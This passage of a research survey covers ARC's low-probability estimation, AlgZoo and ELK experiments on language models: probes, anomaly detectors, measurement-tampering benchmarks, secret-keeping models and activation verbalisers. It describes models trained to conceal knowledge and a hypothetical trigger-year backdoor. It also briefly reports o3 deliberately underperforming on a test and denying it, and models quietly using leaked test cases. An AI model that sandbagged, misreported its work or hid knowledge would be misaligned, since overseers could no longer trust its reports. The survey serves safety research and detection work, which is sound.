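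ARC had a theoretical reason to continue. Importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare output, which can be impossible in practice. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A method like QLD might also offer a new way to make a model safer, because developers could train the model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output without first finding an input that causes it. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them.

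### An independent retest

The ranking depends partly on the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring, which uses true probabilities that nobody would have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment on the same models and input recipes. They used a new family of scores that stay finite when an estimate is zero and let the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

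Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the code that chooses QLD's direction, and they report that the fix improved QLD's performance. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in that code but did not expect them to affect the results.

The table gives average losses when overestimates and underestimates cost about the same. The numbers aren't comparable with those in the first table.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
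|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Parulekar and Liu's method | 17 | 51 | 28 |

QLD now beats both forms of importance sampling by a wide margin, mainly because importance sampling often finds no input that produces the target and returns zero. A setting in the score determines the penalty for a zero, and importance sampling's losses fall steeply when that penalty is milder. The two studies therefore support the limited conclusion that importance sampling gives more informative estimates once someone has calibrated them against the truth, but QLD's estimates are safer when nobody can do so.

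QLD tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. This bias is useful to an auditor who fears missing a danger, but it shows that the independence assumption is wrong in a consistent way. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD had the lowest average loss of all four methods.

Their own method also works on the values just before the output, and breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. About 15 such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD, and its lead over QLD disappears in some comparisons when the least reliable reference probabilities are removed.

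The new method needs a model of how the network's internal values vary. ARC's successful estimates for random networks rely on those values being nearly Gaussian. Parulekar and Liu tried a Gaussian model on the two-layer transformer with hexadecimal inputs, and its estimates were at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of 12 target tokens. A model that allowed more extreme values underestimated by that much for only one token. The choice of model mattered much less for two other kinds of input. The test is small, but it shows that an approximation that suits random weights can fail badly on a trained network.

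### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Other researchers, with ARC's support, tried to prove facts about a trained network instead of estimating them. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote a range of proofs, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy for the network.

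One can always prove the exact accuracy by running the network on every possible input, but the proof is very long. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Knowing how the network operates makes it possible to write proofs between these extremes.

For example, suppose a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63. Checking every input would take 64^4, or about 16.8 million, runs. Suppose also that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. A proof could check that the larger number gets more attention in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. It would also have to account for whatever this description leaves out, such as the small amount of attention the other numbers still get.

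That allowance was the main obstacle. As the proofs got shorter, the guaranteed accuracy fell further below the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that many small errors with no useful pattern add up. A proof has to allow for the case where they all do as much harm as possible, even if they would normally cancel out.

In this work, Gross and colleagues found what they called preliminary evidence that understanding a network leads to shorter proofs about it. They also found that a tighter bound indicates a more faithful description of the network. But they had to supply the description themselves, and they learned nothing qualitatively new from the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations from other methods.

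ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. As an alternative, Gabriel Wu heuristically estimated the accuracy of the network the proofs had covered. The method roughly follows one of the proofs but replaces the worst-case allowance for each error with a best guess. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

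This was a derived prediction about a trained network, and it was fairly accurate. However, a proved lower bound is easy to beat on accuracy, because it can't exceed the true value in any case that the proof cannot rule out. Comparing the estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of compute would be a harder test.

The same post proposes surprise accounting, a way to measure how much an explanation explains. It adds the information needed to state the explanation to the surprise that remains afterwards, both in bits. ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases. Treating each output as a coin flip gives 256 bits of surprise. Stating that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, takes 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107. Stating that the lower half of the circuit computes the exact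 opposite of the upper half takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise, because either a statement or its opposite is always true. For a trained network, ARC considers an explanation complete when the total is as low as the number of bits of selection that training applied. Under this rule, a table of memorised answers is a good explanation only if no shorter one exists.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained to perform simple tasks on sequences of numbers or symbols. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

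| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The smallest of these networks has to pick the smaller of two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁. Its answer depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four of the regions, the sizes of *a*₀ and *a*₁ guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in a thin wedge where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are almost equal. The wedge covers 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured error rate. Finding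 this error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

Surprise accounting assigns the explanation about 40 bits of surprise. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied. The analysis also shows how to set the weights by hand so that the network never makes a mistake.

Checking every region of the 32-parameter network would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. The number of regions grows exponentially with network size, so the method stops working for larger networks.

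The researchers looked for recognisable quantities among the 432-parameter network's 16 hidden units and worked out approximately what five of them compute. One computes the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others compute the largest number with some other position left out. In the list 3, 9, 7, the largest number is 9, or 7 if the 9 is left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. However, they could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the handmade one, and the errors in their approximations grew as they moved on to more complicated units.

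ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as sampling can. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggested averaging the estimation error over many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its weights. Two readers soon described more of the circuit. One found a formula for four units based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that accuracy rises to 100% if every input except the two largest is set to zero, and that the units represent positions as points along a spiral. Their descriptions came partly from watching the network run, whereas ARC wanted everything deduced from the weights. Neither reader showed in that discussion that an estimate could match sampling.

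ARC wrote that success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be "a major research breakthrough". Modern language models can easily do the tasks these networks perform, so a method that fails on these networks is unlikely to fully explain a language model.

AlgZoo also contains the closest thing to ontology identification in ARC's work on trained networks. The researchers found which unit represents a human concept, "the largest number so far". They found it by inspecting the weights, as other interpretability researchers do, rather than by using heuristic arguments, and ARC described the analysis as mainly a warm-up for the algorithms it wants. The search was also much easier because the network's task was to find the second-largest number, which anyone would expect to involve maxima.

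### Training one layer

The Alignment Research Center has also tried to extend its theory to cover training directly. In November 2025 it reported progress on networks with a very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation is unreliable for these networks because it drops high-order cumulants, which training can make the most important ones.

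The proposed method first describes the network by the coefficients of a polynomial that closely approximates it. The estimator receives these coefficients as advice, and ARC believes a second algorithm could learn them while the network trains. The method then uses the coefficients to calculate the statistics of the output, which requires summing an infinite series. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, a computer can approximate the sum by brute force. For less extreme sizes, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to decide which terms to ignore.

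Even a complete solution would cover a narrow case, because a network whose first layer stays random can only learn how to combine the random features it already has. ARC called the setting fairly narrow and did not know whether the finished algorithm would be faster or slower than sampling in practice. The results it published in the following months were about random networks and the hand analysis of AlgZoo.

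### From rare tokens to catastrophes

Low probability estimation starts with an exact definition of the event. In the language model experiments, the event was that a particular token had the highest score, which involves no human concept. Wu and Hilton suggested that the approach could also cover less formal events. For instance, one could define "the model writes buggy code" as "GPT-4 says the code contains a bug".

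That definition measures GPT-4's opinion, so, like ARC's 2026 plan, it misses whatever the model successfully hides. Hilton treated the definition of a catastrophe as a separate issue and argued that calculating the probability of a well-defined event is hard enough to deserve study by itself.

People at Hilton's talk raised two further objections. One person asked why the probability of a catastrophe on ordinary inputs should reveal anything about inputs an adversary has chosen. Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a 2032 newspaper that would convince it, but they could randomise details such as the president's name so that a few of the possible newspapers would. An estimator might then detect that passing three internal checks would trigger the bad behaviour, even if nobody could find an input that passes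 all three. Testers would still have to think of a suitable range of inputs, which Hilton compared to a difficulty that adversarial training already has.

The other objection was that real dangers would probably involve long interactions rather than a single output. Hilton agreed that the method would have to handle a model that writes at length and runs programs, and said this sounded "scarily ambitious".

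Matolcsi's critique of ARC's agenda predates most of the work on matching sampling. ARC noted in Winer's 2026 essay that the critique omits much of what ARC now considers central. The newer work does not resolve his concern about facts that a network learns from the world, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The tasks in AlgZoo and the search for the largest number have complete mathematical definitions, so there are no such facts to explain. The language models learned from real text, but the researchers tested them on random strings and did not try to use QLD to explain what the models had learned.

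## What have experiments on language models found about latent knowledge?

From 2022, other groups studied ARC's questions in real language models. They found that a model often contains a correct answer that it doesn't give, and that simple tools can often recover it. But the tools sometimes detect something else that usually agrees with the truth, and people could already express and check nearly all the hidden facts.

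### A search for consistent answers

The answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this fact to look for a model's knowledge without giving it any correct answers to learn from. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
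2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations, the internal values it computes along the way.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the last word doesn't dominate the comparison.
4. Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to give each text a probability of being true.

Let *p*⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability that it gives to the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

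(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises uncertainty, because otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS applied to UnifiedQA's activations stayed at about 83%.

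The probe kept finding the right answer while the model gave a wrong one, which looked like a step towards ELK. But the loss is the same if every "yes" and "no" is swapped, so it can't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". The researchers scored whichever reading was more accurate on each test set.

A probe can also minimize the loss by tracking something other than truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, some probe that tracks the grouping has zero loss. Let *h* be 1 for questions in the first group and 0 for the rest, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The theorem doesn't show that training finds such probes, so the researchers tested this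 too.

Researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS could no longer tell good reviews from bad ones. In many runs, its probe sorted the reviews by the added word with 100% accuracy. In another test, each prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers noted a simpler explanation for that result, which is that the probe might only be detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

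A third test is harder to explain away. The prompt showed that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't give her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given on texts about companies, but did well on other topics. Two simpler methods that ignore consistency were much less affected.

ARC had argued in the ELK report that a bad reporter could make up consistent answers. Alice's beliefs are a natural source of such answers, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expected the problem to last, because representing what many different groups of people believe helps a model predict internet text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed another way to normalise the activations before probing, but most later work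 used probes trained on labelled answers.

### Models that err on cue

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built models whose hidden knowledge researchers could check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". For instance, when the prompt contains "Bob", a model places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

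In the main test, the researchers imitated ELK by training probes only on Alice's easy questions and then applying them to Bob's hard ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Probe | AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained to give Bob's answers, tested on Bob's prompts | 0.53 |
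| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's prompts | 0.79 |
| Trained to give correct answers, tested on Alice's prompts | 0.87 |

The best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Without that change in difficulty, it recovered 89%. CCS, whose supposed advantage was that it could learn without labels, recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including hard ones that nobody had labelled.

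On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on the training questions as the best probe from any layer. This rule needs no examples of Bob's behaviour, but it rests on an observation about these networks and may not work for others.

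### Tampering with the measurements

Redwood Research, another safety organisation, built a closer copy of ARC's vault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses short generated Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a Diamond object. Three measurements check the list's contents, including their hardness and shininess. In some programs, the robber removes the diamond but all three measurements still indicate that it is there, perhaps because a rock of the same hardness has taken its place.

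The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself. They had a trusted set in which the measurements were always right, and a larger untrusted set in which they were sometimes wrong. In one technique, they trained a probe to recognise contradictory measurements, hoping it would also respond to successful tampering. ARC's idea of looking for half-finished tampering relies on a similar clue.

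Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. On stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, the contradiction probe did best but remained well below a probe trained on the true answers. No technique made significant progress on the most practical task, spotting incorrect programs that pass all their tests. In that dataset, failed tampering never left strong evidence, so the techniques lacked the clue that had helped elsewhere.

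### Anomaly detectors

Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection on their quirky models. They fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions and tested how well it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The average AUROC was 0.95, but a detector could get a perfect score from the name "Bob" alone.

EleutherAI then made the test fairer. For *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, the team used 16 names that triggered Alice's behaviour and 16 that triggered Bob's, and tested the detectors on names that they had not seen. It compared several kinds of evidence:

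- **Activations.** The detector measures how far a model's internal values lie from those in trusted cases. Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for the directions in which trusted cases normally vary. Local outlier factor checks whether a case is more isolated than its nearest neighbours.
- **Attribution.** The detector estimates how much the model's answer would change if parts of its computation took different values. This is closer to ARC's aim of finding an unusual reason for an answer.
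- **Probe shift.** The detector estimates how much the same kind of change would disrupt a probe trained to predict the model's answer.

The table gives average AUROC across the sets of questions. The last detector had access to a whole batch of unlabelled test cases, while the others judged each case separately.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
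| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, whole batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The more mechanistic detectors did slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that none of its new methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Combining mechanistic and activation-based evidence didn't help much either.

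Average scores varied widely between tasks. On Llama, detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic but close to 0.5 on everything else. On three of the other tasks, Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on review sentiment and city population, but detectors still averaged only 0.53 and 0.49 on those tasks.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found that mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) worked well when Alice's and Bob's prompts produced activations that were far apart, and poorly when the activations were close together. The team concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these detectors would not reliably catch. It called the results discouraging and gave MAD a lower priority.

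The science questions also happened to test whether detectors can handle harmless novelty. Over 99% of the trusted examples had the answer "true", while over 99% of the test examples had the answer "false", so even Alice's honest answers looked unfamiliar. Detectors on Mistral averaged 0.52 on these questions. Matolcsi feared this kind of false alarm, although the population questions had a similar imbalance and detectors on Mistral averaged 0.91 there.

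None of these detectors used a heuristic argument, so the results don't test ARC's own approach, though they do count against the hope that simple methods would be enough.

### The truth or the expected answer?

Many researchers now propose using probes as lie detectors. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reported that probes on Google's Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) exceeded an AUROC of 0.96 on clean benchmarks but were fragile when the kind of text changed.

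*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes one such failure particularly clearly. A model has access to a secret bit and must give its true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. Researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, where the truth and the required answer always match, and then apply it to conversations with rivals.

Across four models, the probes' average AUROC on deceptive cases was 0.376. This is worse than guessing (0.5), so the probes tended to rate the false value as the true one. Because the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, a probe's AUROC for detecting that answer is 1 minus its AUROC for detecting the truth, or 0.624 on average. A probe trained with suitable labels could still find the truth in the activations.

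This is a small version of the ELK report's central problem. As with the direct translator and the human simulator, the training data fit both the truth and the prescribed answer, and the probes mostly learned the prescribed answer. In the middle layers of their models, Mallen and colleagues had found probes that learned the truth. Neither result is a general rule, because the training data allow both.

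*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests a case even closer to the human simulator, using a dataset that separates what is true from what the user expects to hear. Many lie-detector probes failed on this dataset. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. Such a probe is useful where labels exist, but ELK is about cases without labels.

A theorem from June 2026 supports looking inside models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that training a model with feedback only on its behaviour cannot guarantee that it will be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may instead produce a model that predicts how people will evaluate its answers. The theorem makes the ELK report's informal argument precise, but it doesn't rule out methods that examine how a model reaches its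 answers.

### Models with secrets

In another group of experiments, researchers train a model to use a fact while denying knowledge of it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, started with a model that hints at a secret word but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the prompt or the training data, so the model has to infer it.

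The group added two more kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One model follows an encoded instruction without revealing what it is. The other tailors its advice to whether the user is male or female, but denies having that information. A smaller language model acts as an auditor and tries to guess the secret using various tools.

The two methods that performed best in all three settings needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. In the other, the auditor had the model write the user's next message, since training had taught the model to keep secrets only in its own replies. Tools that read activations also improved the auditor's guesses in every setting, but by less.

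The success of sentence completion is a mixed result for ELK. It shows that a simple technique can expose a secret that a model can already put into words. The technique can't help with knowledge that the model has no words for, and it might fail on a model that had learned to conceal information more thoroughly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies a more natural case, models that their developers trained to censor information.

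### Putting activations into words

A probe tests for one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance. Since late 2025, several groups have trained language models to describe activations more freely. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers ordinary questions about them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, a weakness its developers had already reported.

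Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic proposed natural language autoencoders, which don't need questions with known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes their two parts, a verbaliser that turns an activation into an English description and a reconstructor that estimates the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original activation.

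This is nearly the same design that won the most prizes in the ELK contest, and ARC's objection that the descriptions could become a private code also applies to it.

Something like this seems to happen. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports that in an early natural language autoencoder by Chalnev, a description was enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high figure as a sign that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

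The descriptions also contain false statements about the text the model was reading, including invented quotations. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, further training doesn't make these false statements less frequent.

In tests by another researcher, Anurin, a verbaliser's descriptions still worked with a reconstructor trained with a different verbaliser, but the swap cancelled about 20% to 60% of the gains from the main stage of training. Much of the useful content is therefore in language that other models can use. The rest may be a private convention between the verbaliser and its own reconstructor, or the models may just focus on different things.

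A simpler worry is that the verbaliser mostly repeats the text the model has just read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that both parts are first trained on summaries that Anthropic's Claude wrote of the preceding text, because training was unstable without this step. A verbaliser could do well by guessing that text, which reveals little about how the model interpreted it.

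Models that keep a secret word provide a good check. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives models with different secrets the same user message, so if a description names the right word, the word can't have come from the message. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. The method did less well at detecting models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned. On that task it beat a method that only observed the models' behaviour, but not the best existing tools.

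### Did any experiment involve an alien concept?

None of these experiments was designed to create a mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones. The hidden facts included the hemisphere of a city, the result of a sum, the user's gender and the word "gold". Often a probe that computes a weighted sum of activations could find the answer, so the translation from the model's representation was simple. Success shows that researchers can read out concepts a model shares with humans, but leaves open whether they can translate concepts that humans lack.

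Mallen and colleagues explained that they couldn't run experiments on questions that defeat human experts, because nobody would know whether a method had found the right answer. So they used questions that people can answer and stipulated that these were hard for the model's trainers. Friedl and colleagues make a similar simplification in their theorem, where every question is about a variable that the person and the AI both have.

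The closest case to a real mismatch comes from chess. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found patterns in its games that don't appear in human ones, and taught some of the underlying concepts to four leading grandmasters by showing them example positions. All four then got better at solving such positions. This is evidence that a network can have useful concepts that people lack, and that experts can learn at least some of them. But ELK requires finding an existing human concept in the model, rather than teaching people new ones.

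*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier study of the same program, reports that probes could predict many existing human chess concepts from the network's activations, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. This is probably better evidence about ontology identification than most results on language models, because language models could have picked up human concepts from the human writing they learn from. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers could label chess positions with the concepts they were looking for, and humans and AlphaZero play by the same rules.

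Language models sometimes associate words in ways that make no sense to people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught models new words for certain kinds of answer and asked them what the words meant. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) retells one case, in which a model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant answering in a single sentence. Asking for "a lack answer" did produce much shorter replies. The association is strange, but the concept of a short answer is an ordinary human one.

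Researchers disagree about how much it matters that the experiments test only facts that already have names. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts, because these only partly overlap with human ones. If so, the experiments leave out the main difficulty.

The opposing view is that shared concepts are what matter in practice. The cases of concealment that Cywiński and colleagues cite are easy to describe in ordinary language. OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly on a test and then denied it, and other models used leaked test cases for programming problems without saying so. People already understand what cheating on a test means, but they need a tool that detects it reliably, which would be valuable even if no model ever developed a concept that humans lack. Mallen and colleagues pointed out that a tool can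 also help without being very accurate if its mistakes differ from those of the model and its human overseers.

For current language models, more evidence supports the practical view. Most of the failures above involved concepts that people and models share, and came from probes that followed the expected answer or detectors that missed a change in behaviour. Better translation between ontologies would not have prevented them. But these experiments are poor at revealing a mismatch between human and model concepts. If a probe for a human concept fails, the model may not know the answer, it may represent the answer in a form that the probe can't read, or it may have no corresponding concept. A low score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

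## What has the natural abstractions program proved?

The experiments on language models left open how often a machine's concepts fail to match human ones. Wentworth's program uses mathematics to address that question by working out when two minds must share a concept. Its main result, a theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), gives an exact condition under which one agent's concept can always be worked out from another's. The theorem is correct, but it covers only concepts that can be determined from either of two separate pieces of evidence alone. The tampering described in the ELK report can violate that condition.

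### Information at a distance

The Telephone Theorem, from 2021, made precise Wentworth's idea that concepts summarise the information that matters far away. It is named after the game in which children whisper a message down a line. Let *M*₀ be the original message and *M*ₙ what the *n*th child hears. Each child hears only the previous one, so the information that *M*ₙ carries about *M*₀ falls or stays the same at every step and must converge to a limit.

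Wentworth showed that the information about *M*₀ that survives in the limit is contained in quantities that pass unchanged from each *M*ₙ to the next. Specifically, there are functions *f*ₙ such that *f*ₙ₊₁(*M*ₙ₊₁) = *f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) with probability approaching 1, and *f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) contains all the information *M*ₙ still has about *M*₀.

Suppose the message is two bits long. Each child gets the first bit wrong 10% of the time but always repeats the second correctly. After ten whispers, the first bit is right only 55% of the time, and the last child has less than 0.01 bits of information about its original value. In Wentworth's box of gas, the total energy is preserved like the second bit, while information about a single molecule's position is lost like the first.

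Another result from 2021 concerns the form that such summaries take. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, is about repeated independent measurements that depend on an unknown quantity θ. Usually, a summary that keeps everything the measurements reveal about θ has to grow with the number of measurements. If a summary of fixed size is enough, then under some technical conditions the probability of a measurement *x* must have the form

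*p*(*x* | θ) = *h*(*x*) exp(η(θ) · *T*(*x*) − *A*(θ)),

and the summary is just the total of *T*(*x*) over all the measurements. For a coin, *T* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the summary is the number of heads. Wentworth generalised the theorem to variables that differ from one another and may interact, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. If a short summary exists, nearly all the variables contribute to it through a sum of this kind. This suggested that natural concepts might have a simple, recognisable form, but the later theorem about translation doesn't depend on it.

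In 2022 Wentworth began to define abstractions by redundancy instead of distance, because information that reaches many distant places must be present in all of them at once. He defined an abstraction as the information that one could still recover after losing any single part of a system. This definition led to natural latents.

### Two conditions and a coin

Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observed parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable, meaning a quantity that a model uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

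- **Mediation:** *P*[*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ] = *P*[*X*₁ | Λ] *P*[*X*₂ | Λ]. To someone who knows Λ, *X*₁ reveals nothing more about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) illustrates this with an art project. Alice draws random purple and green lines and sends Bob only the green ones, and Bob adds his own random purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent because they are visible in each picture and are all that the pictures have in common.

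Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. The mediation error is the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only *X*₁ or only *X*₂.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times. If you know the bias, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. Each batch alone also gives an estimate of the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard deviation, √(0.25/1,000), if the coin is nearly fair). A single flip has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so it gives very little information about the bias. The bias is therefore roughly a natural latent over the two batches, but not over two single flips.

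It is only roughly one because the exact bias has infinitely many decimal places, and no finite batch can determine them all. A coarser latent is easier to recover but omits some of what the batches share. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The table shows how three possible latents divide the error.

| Latent | Shared information it leaves out | Uncertainty about it after seeing only the second batch |
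|---|---|---|
| Whether the first batch was mostly heads | 2.9 bits | 0.06 bits |
| The first batch's share of heads, sorted into ten equal bands | About 1.0 bits | About 0.4 bits |
| The exact bias | None | Unlimited |

Some pairs of variables have no good natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both variables, and the variables are independent once that value is known. Suppose two sensors each read 0 or 1 and agree 90% of the time. Every combination of readings can occur, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from either sensor alone. If the latent is the first sensor's reading, someone who sees only the second has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Using no latent leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained.

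### The translation theorem

Suppose that Alice and Bob have learned different models of the same world. The theorem assumes that they agree on the probability of every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each agent's latents account for all the dependence between *X*₁ and *X*₂. It doesn't otherwise restrict Bob's concepts. Alice can be sure that her latent Λ^A is a function of Bob's latent Λ^B, whatever Λ^B is, if and only if Λ^A is a natural latent.

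The proof that a natural latent is enough takes only a few steps:

1. For any fixed value of Λ^B, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent.
2. So *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂), which depend on one part each, are also independent.
3. But both equal Λ^A, so they always equal each other.
4. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if they are constant. Each value of Λ^B therefore allows only one value of Λ^A.

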